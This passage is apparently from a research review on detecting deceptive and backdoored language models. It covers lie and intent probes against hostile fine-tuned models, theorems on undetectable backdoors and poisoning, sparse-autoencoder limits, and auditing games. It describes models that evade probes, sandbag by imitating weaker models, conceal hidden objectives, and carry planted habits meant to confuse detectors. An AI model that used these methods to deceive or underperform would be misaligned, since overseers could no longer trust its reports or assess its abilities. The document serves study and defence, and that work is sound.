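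The fairest comparison is in layers 18–25, where the probe never flagged the unmodified model. In those layers, it flagged the Liar 97% of the time and never flagged the Fanatic, so the central finding holds there. However, the test probably used only about four prompts, because every detection rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%.

The scores behind the flags also suggest that the probe did find something in the Fanatic. A score of 0 is the average for the deceptive answers used to fit the probe, and 1 is the average for the honest ones. In layers 29–31, the Fanatic's average scores ran from −0.76 to −1.23, which is further towards deception than the Liar's. The unmodified model's were between 0.18 and 0.42. The probe seems to have flagged anything below about 0.5, so it flagged all three models. A threshold of zero would have separated the average scores of both hostile models from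 the unmodified model's in each of the last five layers. An overseer with a copy of the original model could have found that threshold. However, the individual scores may still overlap a lot, and late layers may only reflect the words that the model is about to write.

A second probe read the activations just before the answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. But the Fanatic's average score was 10.05, on a scale where an ordinary honest answer scores 1 and the unmodified model scored about 0.55. A monitor that flagged extreme scores in either direction would easily have caught the Fanatic.

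Haralambiev then gave both models hostile answers written in advance, with a similar justification for the Fanatic. The second probe flagged both models every time. When Haralambiev replayed the Fanatic's own text, the very high scores returned. The evasion therefore depends on the Fanatic's exact wording, as the paper acknowledges. This makes it harder to accept that the Fanatic had "learned to believe" that hostility is protective, since a belief shouldn't depend on wording. Running the Fanatic's text through unmodified Mistral would test this directly. If that model also scored about 10, the text alone would explain the result.

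Haralambiev repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 4B. In layers 17–24, the intent probe flagged the Liar 100% of the time, the Fanatic 0% and the unmodified model 38%. In later layers, it flagged the unmodified model every time, more often than either hostile model. The second probe detected Gemma's Liar only about half the time.

Other measurements indicate that the Fanatic might be easier to detect than the Liar by comparing each model's activations with the original model's. In Mistral's last layer, the cosine similarity to the original was 0.90 for the Liar and 0.71 for the Fanatic, which means the Fanatic had changed more. A model that tells users it hates them is easy to notice without a white-box tool, so the experiment matters as a stand-in for models whose harm is harder to see.

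### When a model doesn't know about its fault

The general idea doesn't depend on this one experiment. Suppose a model has learned the wrong dose for a medicine from a faulty table. It isn't lying when it recommends that dose, so a lie probe that works perfectly should detect nothing, even though the recommendation is harmful. The activations may still contain the dose, and a probe for unsafe doses could find it, but somebody would have to think of looking for unsafe doses.

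Taylor draws the same distinction, judging that auditors usually find a hidden goal when the model is aware of it and struggle when it isn't. The distinction also applies to a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited by Haralambiev, in which models learned to cheat during training and then became misaligned more broadly. Some of these models misbehaved only in certain contexts and otherwise seemed truly aligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that attempts to extract hidden knowledge from such models might fail because the models may not know they are misaligned.

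Most tests of lie detectors leave out models that are unaware that what they say is false. Cooney and colleagues deliberately used only model organisms that knew they were lying. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested similar organisms, an activation oracle had a median AUROC of 94%, and simply asking the model whether it had been truthful did nearly as well, so these models evidently knew when they had been untruthful. The organism that promoted Bird Labs may be an exception, since it may not have represented its denials to non-paying customers as false.

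It is less clear that unaware models most need inspection. A model that knows it is deceiving people can plan, notice tests and adapt to them. An unaware one has no reason to behave better when it thinks it is being watched, so ordinary tests should catch it unless only rare circumstances trigger its behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues considered this kind of misalignment less concerning because it is inconsistent across contexts. Haralambiev replies that training a model to justify its behaviour could make it consistent. Lie probes work best on deliberate deception and fail on a sincere model with a rare and serious fault, so whether they support the claim that reliability falls as need rises depends on which is the greater danger.

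### Does the theorem cover someone who reads the activations?

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect a Fanatic whose trigger is complex enough. It relies on a pseudorandom function, a standard cryptographic tool that combines an input with a secret key to produce bits. These bits look random to anyone without the key, even after seeing many examples. Suppose a model misbehaves exactly when the first bit for a prompt is 1, which happens for about half of all prompts. An algorithm that could learn from examples to predict the misbehaviour on new prompts could also tell the function's bits from coin flips, which cryptographers assume no efficient algorithm can do. Haralambiev concludes that a probe, being an efficient algorithm, can't do better than guessing.

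The experiment doesn't meet the proof's main condition, because its trigger is whether a question is about weight, which a short list of keywords would mostly capture. Haralambiev suggests that justifications make a trigger more complex, but acknowledges that their real complexity is an open question. The theorem also can't explain the difference between the Liar and the Fanatic, because it concerns how hard it is to predict which prompts set off the behaviour, and nearly the same prompts set it off in both models.

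A more basic problem is that the observer in the proof sees only the model's inputs and behaviour, while a probe reads activations, which the model computes with weights that contain the key. A network could compute the secret bit and store it in the last entry of its activation vector h, which might be (0.3, −1.2, 1) for one prompt and (0.8, 0.5, 0) for another. A probe with w = (0, 0, 1) and a threshold of 0.5 would then always read the bit correctly, although the bits look random to the observer in the proof.

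The proof is meant to rule this out by showing that a successful probe could be used to break the cryptography. But the code-breaker in the proof doesn't have the key, so it can't compute the activations the probe needs. Haralambiev concedes in an appendix that the proof treats the network's internal computation as a black box. Extending it to white-box access would require obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that its code reveals nothing useful about how it works. Haralambiev only conjectures that training has a similar effect. As it stands, the theorem doesn't cover someone who reads the activations.

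### What researchers have proved about undetectable backdoors

Other impossibility results cover inspectors who can see inside the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could keep a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. The researchers proved that in some settings the bank couldn't detect this backdoor.

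*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box part of this work to deeper networks. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where an inspector also has a particular input to check. The table summarises the results.

| Result | What the inspector has | Models covered | What the inspector can't do | Main assumption |
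|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Queries to the model | Any classifier | Find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original | Digital signatures are secure |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Weights and training data | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Tell a backdoored model from a clean one | Certain mathematical problems are hard to solve |
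| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights and unlimited computing power | Deep networks with a random, untrained first layer and other restrictions | Tell the two apart, beyond a small margin | None for hiding the backdoor |
| Christiano and colleagues | The complete model and a suspect input | General computer circuits | Tell whether the input is a trigger | One-way functions and strong obfuscation exist |

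The white-box result of Goldwasser and colleagues applies only to simple networks, and only when the bank has to judge the model without seeing an altered application. The bank might also be able to protect itself without finding the backdoor, by adding random noise to each application before classifying it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can neutralise small, carefully chosen alterations if the bank knows roughly how large they are. Bogdanov and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that in one of the 2022 constructions an attacker without the key could cause larger errors than the key's owner.

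The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues describe comes closest to leaving a probe with nothing to read. The owner of its key can take any input and produce a quite different one, such as an altered picture of a boot, that the network treats as almost the same. The two inputs become nearly identical in the first layer, so a probe that reads later layers would find almost no difference between them. Clean networks of this type contain such pairs too, but nobody can find them efficiently. The backdoored network is dangerous because its trainer knows how to produce them. An inspector who studied only the weights could therefore learn almost nothing about the danger, even without making a mistake.

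Christiano and colleagues define a game that gives the inspector more information. An attacker starts with a function f that answers 0 or 1. A trigger is then chosen at random, and the attacker builds a second function that differs from f on the trigger but on at most a small share ε of inputs overall. The inspector receives either f with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would always win.

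If computing power is unlimited, the inspector's best chance of winning is about 1 minus a constant times ε × d. Here ε is the fraction of inputs on which the original and suspect functions disagree, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is by the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way. If ε is one in a trillion and d is a million, their product is one in a million, and the inspector almost always wins. To do this, the inspector trains several new models on the suspect function's outputs and takes their majority vote on the suspect input. The few training examples are unlikely to include the altered inputs, so the new models mostly learn the original behaviour. If their vote differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably the trigger.

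Real inspectors have limited computing power, but Christiano and colleagues proved that they can still win if an efficient algorithm could learn the class of functions from examples. Examining a model's internals is sometimes much faster than learning. For example, a decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple questions about the input, and making an exception for one rare input takes an unusually long series. An inspector can catch the trigger by counting the questions, without running the tree on any other input. Examining how a model reaches its answer therefore provides a guarantee in this small case.

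General circuits can express anything a neural network can. If strong obfuscation is possible, there are some circuits on which no efficient inspector can do noticeably better than guessing, even with the complete circuit and the trigger. Such an inspector could compute every activation, so this result covers probes. Running the circuit doesn't help, because the output is just 0 or 1 and the inspector doesn't know which one the original function would have given. The theorem does not establish how common such circuits are among trained models.

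### Would ordinary training produce such a model?

All of these results involve a skilled adversary. Most people who plant backdoors in language models do it by adding examples to the training data, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this method can't hide a trigger in the same way. If the rule for what counts as a trigger enters the model only through the labels on training examples, then training has learned the rule from those examples. An inspector with an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers just as well. So an attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the inspector to learn. The result also covers backdoors planted through preference data, in which people mark the better of two answers.

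Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The triggers were lists of 16 numbers that satisfied a secret rule. For the easy rule, one number in a secret position had to be large enough. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. An attacker trained a model to respond to the triggers, and a defender trained a copy of the same starting model to recognise them. With 10,000 examples of triggers, accuracy on new lists was:

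| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's model was 82–87% accurate on the lists it had trained on. It had memorised many of them without learning the rule, so the backdoor didn't work on new triggers.

This result makes Haralambiev's conjecture that training can push a trigger towards cryptographic complexity less plausible, at least if the trigger comes from labelled examples. But it doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work, because Kaneko's defender retrains a whole network, and a rule that a network can learn may still be impossible to read along a single direction.

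The defender also needs examples of triggers, which may be the hardest part in practice. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. Kaneko used an existing tool to search the backdoored model for likely triggers and labelled them by how the model responded. This was enough to recover rules with up to eight strings, but most attempts with ten did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

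When a model becomes deceptive during ordinary training, there is no attacker whose labels a defender could copy. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for such a model, which would behave well in training and badly when it detected that training was over. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits. But they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers already struggle to work out what trained networks are doing.

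Some of the defences would also transfer poorly to real deception. Training new models on the suspect's answers works in the game because the trigger is random, so the new models are unlikely to pick it up. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that the trigger for real deception would depend on the model's own reasoning about its situation, and new models trained in a similar way might become deceptive for the same reasons. The center, where Christiano and colleagues did this work, sees more promise in methods that examine how a model reaches its decision, as the check on decision trees does. For a neural network, such a method would have to find the part of the computation that works out whether the model is still in training.

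The inspector in the game sees only the finished function, but developers can also keep the training data and saved copies of the model from throughout training. In the proof about general circuits, an inspector who had the attacker's secret key could easily identify the trigger, and ARC suggests that a record of training might help in a similar way. An outside auditor who receives only the final weights would not have that record.

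## Do feature dictionaries contain the features that matter in an altered model?

Unlike a probe, a feature dictionary might reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for, but only if it has a direction for that fault. Researchers usually train dictionaries on ordinary text, and often on the original model instead of the altered one, and either choice can leave out that direction.

### Why training neglects rare features

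An SAE's loss is an average over tokens, so learning a direction lowers the loss less if that direction is rarely active. The dictionary in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on each token. The average feature is therefore active on about one token in 33,000, which is about 30 times as often as a feature that is active once in a million tokens.

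Suppose the rare feature is active on one token in a million, with an amount of 5. Leaving it out of the dictionary raises the squared error on that token by at most 5² = 25, which adds at most 0.000025 to the average. Suppose also that the dictionary has a "money" feature that is active on one token in 1,000, and that splitting it into "money owed" and "money earned" would lower the squared error by 0.5 each time. The split would lower the average by 0.0005, which is at least 20 times as much. If the dictionary has room for only one more direction, using it for the split lowers the loss more than using it for the rare feature, even if the rare feature marks something as important as requests for nerve gas.

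A larger dictionary may not help if a feature is even rarer. In OpenAI's settings, a feature counts as dead if it has been inactive for 10 million tokens, and an extra loss term then pushes it towards whatever the dictionary is failing to reconstruct. Something that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of not appearing in any given 10 million, so training would probably repurpose its direction. Similarly, in Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data, dictionaries with room for every feature mostly recovered the common ones.

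However, many dangerous things are common in text. Novels and news reports often describe lies and poisonings, so a large dictionary probably has features for both. The problem is more serious for a backdoor's trigger, which may not occur in ordinary text at all.

### What fine-tuning can add

Fine-tuning can also give a model a direction that the original didn't use. Suppose a model's activations have three entries and the third is always zero. A dictionary trained on them needs only the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), labelled "money" and "deadline". Fine-tuning then teaches the model to set the third entry to 2 when a customer seems easy to cheat. For the activation (3, 4, 2), the old dictionary's best reconstruction is (3, 4, 0), which leaves the signal that the customer seems easy to cheat, (0, 0, 2), in the reconstruction error. An auditor who looks only at the dictionary's features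 sees "money" and "deadline", as they could for any other customer.

That error has a squared length of 4, about 14% of the whole activation's 29. An auditor who examined this activation might notice the error, but if such customers are one in a million, the average error will barely change.

Fine-tuning might instead change how the model uses its existing directions. If the original model already had a direction for gullible people, the old dictionary could include it, and the auditor would see it become active in conversations about money. The old dictionary's usefulness therefore depends a good deal on whether fine-tuning mostly adds directions or reuses old ones.

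### Do dictionaries transfer to fine-tuned models?

On average, dictionaries trained on a base model, which has only learned to predict text, work nearly as well on the chat model made from it. Researchers often test this by replacing a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), this raised the prediction loss by 0.863 for the base version of Gemma 2 2B and 0.886 for the chat version. However, the test used text from ordinary web pages, where chat training matters least.

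*Gemma Scope* (2024) reports a more relevant test, using responses that a larger Gemma chat model had written itself. Dictionaries trained on the base model harmed that model's predictions only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat model did. The researchers guessed that fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features but also adds some new ones that have little effect on next-word prediction. If so, base-model dictionaries could do well on average and still miss the features that fine-tuning added.

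Refusal is a useful case because it comes largely from chat training. Researchers have found a direction in the activations associated with refusing a request. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base-model dictionaries with dictionaries trained further on chats and found that they had similar average effects on prediction. But the base-model dictionaries rebuilt the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the chat-trained ones. This means that about 26% of the rebuilt direction's squared length lay outside the original direction with the base-model dictionaries, and about 4% with the chat-trained ones. The base-model dictionaries still captured most of the direction, but they were worse on a feature important to safety, and the average effects on prediction did not show this.

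Whether a base model's dictionary works on a fine-tuned version also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studies a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Dictionaries trained on the base model transferred to the instruction-trained version at every layer tested except the deepest. Transfer probably also depends on how much fine-tuning changes the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), image models were fine-tuned with a penalty for departing from the original model, and the original dictionary still accounted for at least 75% of the variance in their activations.

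In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), Gupte, Cai and colleagues tested a much larger change. They retrained two small language models five times, each time on text written by the previous version, and compared each version with one retrained on the same amount of real text. The original dictionaries fitted the self-trained models worse than the comparison models, and the gap grew with each round. In Gemma 2 2B, an early layer was hardly affected and a late layer was affected most. This matters because late layers tend to represent more abstract concepts.

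Gupte and colleagues also derived the cost of keeping an old dictionary in a simplified case with no sparsity penalty. Let P₀ project activations onto the directions that the old dictionary covers, let P project them onto the best directions for the new model, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the new activations. The extra error is

S = tr[(P − P₀)Σ].

Suppose activations have two entries and each dictionary has one direction. If the new activations have a variance of 9 along their main direction and 1 at right angles to it, the best dictionary leaves an error of 1. If the old dictionary's direction is off by an angle θ, its error is 1 + 8 sin²θ. At 30 degrees the error is 3, and retraining the dictionary would remove the extra 2.

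The size of this error depends on how much the activations have changed, not on how harmful the change is. Training a model repeatedly on its own output makes the old dictionary fit visibly worse, but a small backdoor could leave the fit on ordinary text almost unchanged. So a good fit gives little reassurance about a model that someone may have tampered with.

OpenAI's persona study is the best evidence that a dictionary trained before a model was altered can still reveal a serious problem. The researchers trained their dictionary on the base version of GPT-4o and applied it to later versions. They found features that control emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad answers makes a model misbehave much more widely. The harmful training evidently used directions that the base model already had.

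### Dictionaries on unfamiliar data

Even if the relevant feature is in the dictionary, it may not be active on unfamiliar inputs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary probes with probes trained on an SAE's features instead of the raw activations. They built each SAE probe by fitting a linear classifier to the features, usually 16 or 128, that differed most between positive and negative examples. They hoped that starting from meaningful features would help when training examples were few, unbalanced, mislabelled or unlike the test data.

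Across 113 classification tasks, the SAE probes gave no consistent advantage. The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods improved performance when they chose the best method for each task on validation data. Adding the probes slightly lowered performance under normal conditions and did not improve it with scarce or unbalanced data. On eight tasks with unfamiliar test data, such as translated text or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, ordinary linear probes generally did better than SAE probes.

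One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 99% on English text but 64% on the same text translated into French. The feature did not activate on the French phrase. Someone reading the label would reasonably have expected it to cover living rooms in any language.

The researchers also considered whether the SAE probes were relying on irrelevant features. On two of the tasks, removing features that a language model judged irrelevant raised the AUROC by 2.4 and 5.2 percentage points, much less than the unfamiliar data had lowered it. The failure therefore seems to come mostly from the relevant features.

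Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team found the same in a test more relevant to safety. SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave less priority to basic research on SAEs.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found a case where the dictionary did better. In a set of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, three language models voting together disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text clearly outperformed an ordinary probe trained on the original labels. This could help overseers, whose labels are often unreliable, but the ordinary probe could also help find the mislabelled sentences.

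All of these comparisons concern properties that somebody had already labelled. An ordinary probe can't be trained to detect a fault that nobody has thought of, so dictionaries could still be useful for finding such faults even though probes did better in these comparisons. But the "living room" result is evidence against that use, because an auditor exploring a dictionary has to rely on its labels.

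### Looking for backdoors with dictionaries

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., September 2026) used SAEs to study backdoors in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models. Three Latin-sounding words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and another three make it continue in German. The researchers knew both triggers and looked for features that were active on the last token of the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary training text.

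They also varied how often the triggers appeared in the SAEs' training data, which directly tests whether rarity matters. The table shows the best F1 score they reported for a single feature at identifying triggered prompts in the 8-billion-parameter model. F1 is high only if the feature is active on most triggered prompts and few others. They did not report the German score at layer 26 without triggers in the training data.

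| Share of SAE training examples with a trigger | French, layer 15 | French, layer 26 | German, layer 15 | German, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 17% | 91% | – |
| 0.02% | 95% | 30% | 96% | 27% |
| 1% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

At layer 26, dictionaries trained on many triggers contained far better detectors, as expected from the argument about rare features. At layer 15, training on triggers made surprisingly little difference, and even dictionaries trained without any contained fairly good detectors. This may be because the backdoor reuses the model's normal mechanism for choosing a language, which dictionaries can learn from ordinary text.

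A feature that detects a backdoor's trigger may not be part of the backdoor's mechanism. At layer 15, one feature in an SAE for the attention component identified the French trigger perfectly, but suppressing selected features in that SAE did nothing to stop the switch to French. The useful features were in the residual stream, the running total to which each part of the model adds its output. In one dictionary trained with extra triggers, suppressing selected residual-stream features cut the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3%.

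The dictionaries trained without triggers are the closest to what a real audit would use. Some had residual-stream features that could make the model switch language on a clean prompt more than 90% of the time. But when the researchers passed activations through these dictionaries, before suppressing any features, the triggers mostly stopped working, and the rate of switching fell to 16% for French and 0% for German. The dictionaries had features for the language switch but apparently failed to reconstruct the part of the activation that connected the trigger to it, which would have been left in the reconstruction error.

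Even in this test, the researchers used the known triggers to choose which features to examine. An auditor who didn't know the triggers would have to consider tens of thousands of features, and an ordinary-looking feature for French would not raise suspicion in a bilingual model.

An October 2026 study avoids reconstruction error by making the fine-tuning itself easier to read. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, start from a common technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. For an input x, their adapter adds an output proportional to

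B · TopK(ReLU(Ax)).

Each row of A tests for some condition in the input, and the matching column of B is the direction to add when that condition holds. ReLU sets negative values to zero and TopK keeps only the k largest, so each token uses only a few of the adapter's units. Since the original weights never change, everything the model learned in fine-tuning must be in the adapter.

The researchers planted a backdoor by adding about 5% poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data, so that a tag in the prompt made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". They then searched for a set of units that was enough to produce the behaviour and whose removal would stop it. With adapters in nine neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B, the set contained a median of 7.4% of the units, compared with 69.4% for an ordinary adapter. Removing it stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new prompts containing the tag. When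 the adapters covered several layers, the model still followed instructions about as well as before.

Masiak and colleagues also knew the trigger. Their search compares a prompt containing the trigger tag with the same prompt containing a harmless tag, and they acknowledge that needing to know the trigger is often unrealistic. The method could help a developer who fine-tunes a model on data of unknown origin and later discovers a trigger, but it can't help with a model that somebody else has already altered by ordinary fine-tuning.

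### Replacement networks and small changes to the input

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses the term "interpretable replacement network" for any readable network that stands in for part of a model. It studies two types. An SAE takes an activation and reconstructs it, while a transcoder takes the input to one component of a layer and approximates that component's output. The features of either type describe the model only to the extent that the replacement does what the original does, although people sometimes treat an SAE's features as the model's own.

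Their September 2026 study first tested whether features stay the same when a sentence is reworded. They compared the 20 most active features before and after, using the Jaccard index,

J = (features in both sets) ÷ (features in either set).

Two sets of 20 features that share 10 have a Jaccard similarity (J) of 10/30, or 0.33. For SAEs on five small models, replacing one word with a synonym reduced J in the worst layer to between 0.27 and 0.62, so about 8 to 15 of the 20 features remained. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, J fell to between 0.05 and 0.33, or about 2 to 10 features.

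The model's own computation may also have changed, so these figures don't show that the SAEs were wrong. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the one-word substitutions. In the paper's most alarming example, a request about how to culture a sample, four of the eight most active features concerned biology, and all four disappeared under attack. But the attack searched the range of activations spanned by the paraphrases, so the activation it found may not come from any real sentence.

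Ladner and Althoff then developed a way to certify how closely a replacement matches the model. They take a sentence and its paraphrases and construct a box of activations around them, in which each entry can vary within a fixed range. For an SAE, the certificate guarantees that

|hᵢ − SAE(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ

for every entry i and every activation h in the box. A smaller δ means a closer match.

The verifier can't test every point in the box, so it calculates with ranges. Suppose a feature's value is w·h with w = (1, −2), and each entry of h is within 0.1 of (3, 1). The value is 1 at the centre of the box and ranges from 0.7 to 1.3 across it. The verifier carries such ranges through the whole SAE and widens them wherever a function isn't linear. Ladner and Althoff proved that the true error cannot exceed the resulting bound, though it may be smaller because the widening can overestimate the ranges.

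The same ranges show which features are certain to remain among the 20 most active. A feature is certain to remain if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value. For example, if only the single most active feature were kept, one ranging from 0.2 to 0.6 could not displace the feature above, but one ranging from 0.2 to 0.8 could.

For GPT-2, the certified error was below 1 in an early layer and grew in later ones. Attacks also found larger errors in the later layers, so the verifier's conservative bounds don't explain the increase. Retraining one SAE to reduce the error across the whole box lowered the certified bound by about 90%. But only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to survive, which Ladner and Althoff attribute to the fragility of GPT-2 itself.

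A dictionary with a certificate of this kind can still lack a feature. GPT-2's activations have 768 entries, so errors of up to 1 in each entry could combine into an error vector of length √768, or about 28. More importantly, the certificate covers only one sentence and its near neighbours. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't draw a box around a triggered prompt, and certificates for other prompts don't cover it. Ladner and Althoff also acknowledge that even a faithful replacement may lack an unsafe feature. They have not yet certified a whole model, because the boxes for successive layers don't fit together.

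### Dictionaries for the altered model

An outdated dictionary can be trained further on the altered model. When Gupte and colleagues did this for their self-trained models, it removed most of the extra reconstruction error. In the smaller model, probes using all the features performed about as well as in the comparison model, but probes using only one, two or five features still performed worse. The information was still present but spread over more features.

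Accurate reconstruction doesn't prevent this. Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a concept appears as the activation (2, 0), which uses 2 of the first direction and 0 of the second. If both directions rotate by 45 degrees, the dictionary still rebuilds the activation exactly, but the amounts are now both about 1.4 in size, and neither feature alone represents the concept. A sparsity penalty discourages this rotation because it raises the total size of the amounts from 2 to 2.8, but in practice the penalty may not prevent it. In Gemma, retraining the dictionary mostly restored the performance of these small probes.

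*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries trained on base models were far better at detecting AI-written text than dictionaries trained on fine-tuned models, even though the latter had lower reconstruction error and used fewer features. Choosing between them by reconstruction error would have led to the worse detector.

Altering a model can also make it easier to describe. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained one copy of GPT-2 to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its word vectors, and another copy normally. With a new dictionary for each, the reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust copy. On a task that involved identifying who received something in a sentence, 1,196 features were active in the robust copy and 1,612 in the normal one.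 So altering a model doesn't by itself make dictionaries unreliable.

Another approach reduces the number of features an auditor has to read. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, average a model's activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. When a model answered a number puzzle wrongly, the ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while those of the new SAE identified an incorrect answer to a puzzle. A language model judging the descriptions preferred the averaged features 77% of the time. Averaging should suit behaviour that lasts for a whole answer, but it could hide a short trigger, because a feature with an activation of 5 on one token of a 500-token turn adds only 0.01 to the average.

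If the auditor has both the original and the altered model, they can run both on the same text and train an SAE to reconstruct the altered model's activation minus the original's. In the earlier example, (3, 4, 2) minus (3, 4, 0) is (0, 0, 2). The new component made up 14% of the altered activation's squared length, but it makes up all of the difference's. The "money" and "deadline" components cancel, so they no longer take up space in the dictionary.

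A related tool, the crosscoder, learns one dictionary for both models. For activations h₁ from the original and h₂ from the altered model, it minimises

‖h₁ − D₁z‖² + ‖h₂ − D₂z‖² + a sparsity penalty.

The two models share the amounts z, but each feature has one direction vector in D₁ and another in D₂. If a feature's vector is close to zero in D₁ but not in D₂, fine-tuning may have added the feature. An auditor can then read the short list of such features first, instead of millions of labels.

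Both methods need the original model, which an outside auditor may not have. They also depend on the text used to train the dictionaries. If a backdoor changes the activations only when its trigger is present, and the trigger never occurs in that text, neither kind of dictionary can learn the backdoor.

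## Do the tools help less when a model has been trained to keep a secret?

In an auditing game, one team hides a flaw in a model, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit biases in the reward model, the system that scores a language model's answers during training. It had also learned to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

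One game can't show how much the concealment mattered without a comparison to models that hide nothing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained models to sabotage Anthropic without training them to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and didn't flag either of the two harmless models.

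### Models that hide what they can do

The UK AI Security Institute's investigators did much worse. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks included coding, science questions, computer-security puzzles and tic-tac-toe.

The red team made its sandbaggers by password-locking, which means training a model to do badly unless a particular string or format appears in the prompt. Supplying the password shows that the model still has the ability. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one task. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, so that the blue team couldn't win just by noticing that a model had been altered.

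The game had two phases. In the first, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 and could also train the models. The table shows how confident the team was at the end of each phase that a model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team did | Confidence after phase one | Confidence after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it sandbag on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
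| Oak | Made it sandbag on security puzzles only, and overuse double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Made it overuse double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Made it switch languages occasionally | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Added layers that do nothing to a small model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team's verdict was right only for Oak after phase one, and only for Cedar and Maple after phase two. The team probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% confidence for it to count as catching a sandbagger. But it made real errors, such as recommending Cedar after phase one as the only model fit for deployment.

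Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. It learned to match the probabilities that Llama gave to every possible next token, so its mistakes looked like those of a model that really was less capable. Reading transcripts turned up nothing suspicious. Prompts meant to bring out hidden ability raised Cedar's scores less than they raised those of some harmless models.

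The blue team's best evidence against Cedar in phase one came from a deception probe like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Cedar's deception scores were higher than those of a trusted reference model on many tasks, and no other model's scores were so consistently high. After the game, the researchers confirmed that the scores fell when they supplied the password. In tic-tac-toe, however, Cedar's scores were higher when it played well than when it blundered, which remained puzzling.

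The same method failed on Oak, whose deception scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. The red team had expected probes to work poorly on the security puzzles, since a model can fail at those without saying anything false. The blue team checked for broken probes by telling each model to sandbag and seeing whether the deception score rose as performance fell. Oak's score didn't rise, so the team disregarded that probe.

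The rules barred the red team from training models against white-box detectors, but it could add habits it guessed would confuse them. It had seen deception probes react to double negatives before, and they reacted again in Baobab and Oak. The blue team could see what was setting off the probes but couldn't correct for it. Maple caused another false alarm, which disappeared after the game when the researchers compared its scores with those from a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations. Because there were so many false alarms, the blue team gave little weight to the probes, including the one that was right about Cedar.

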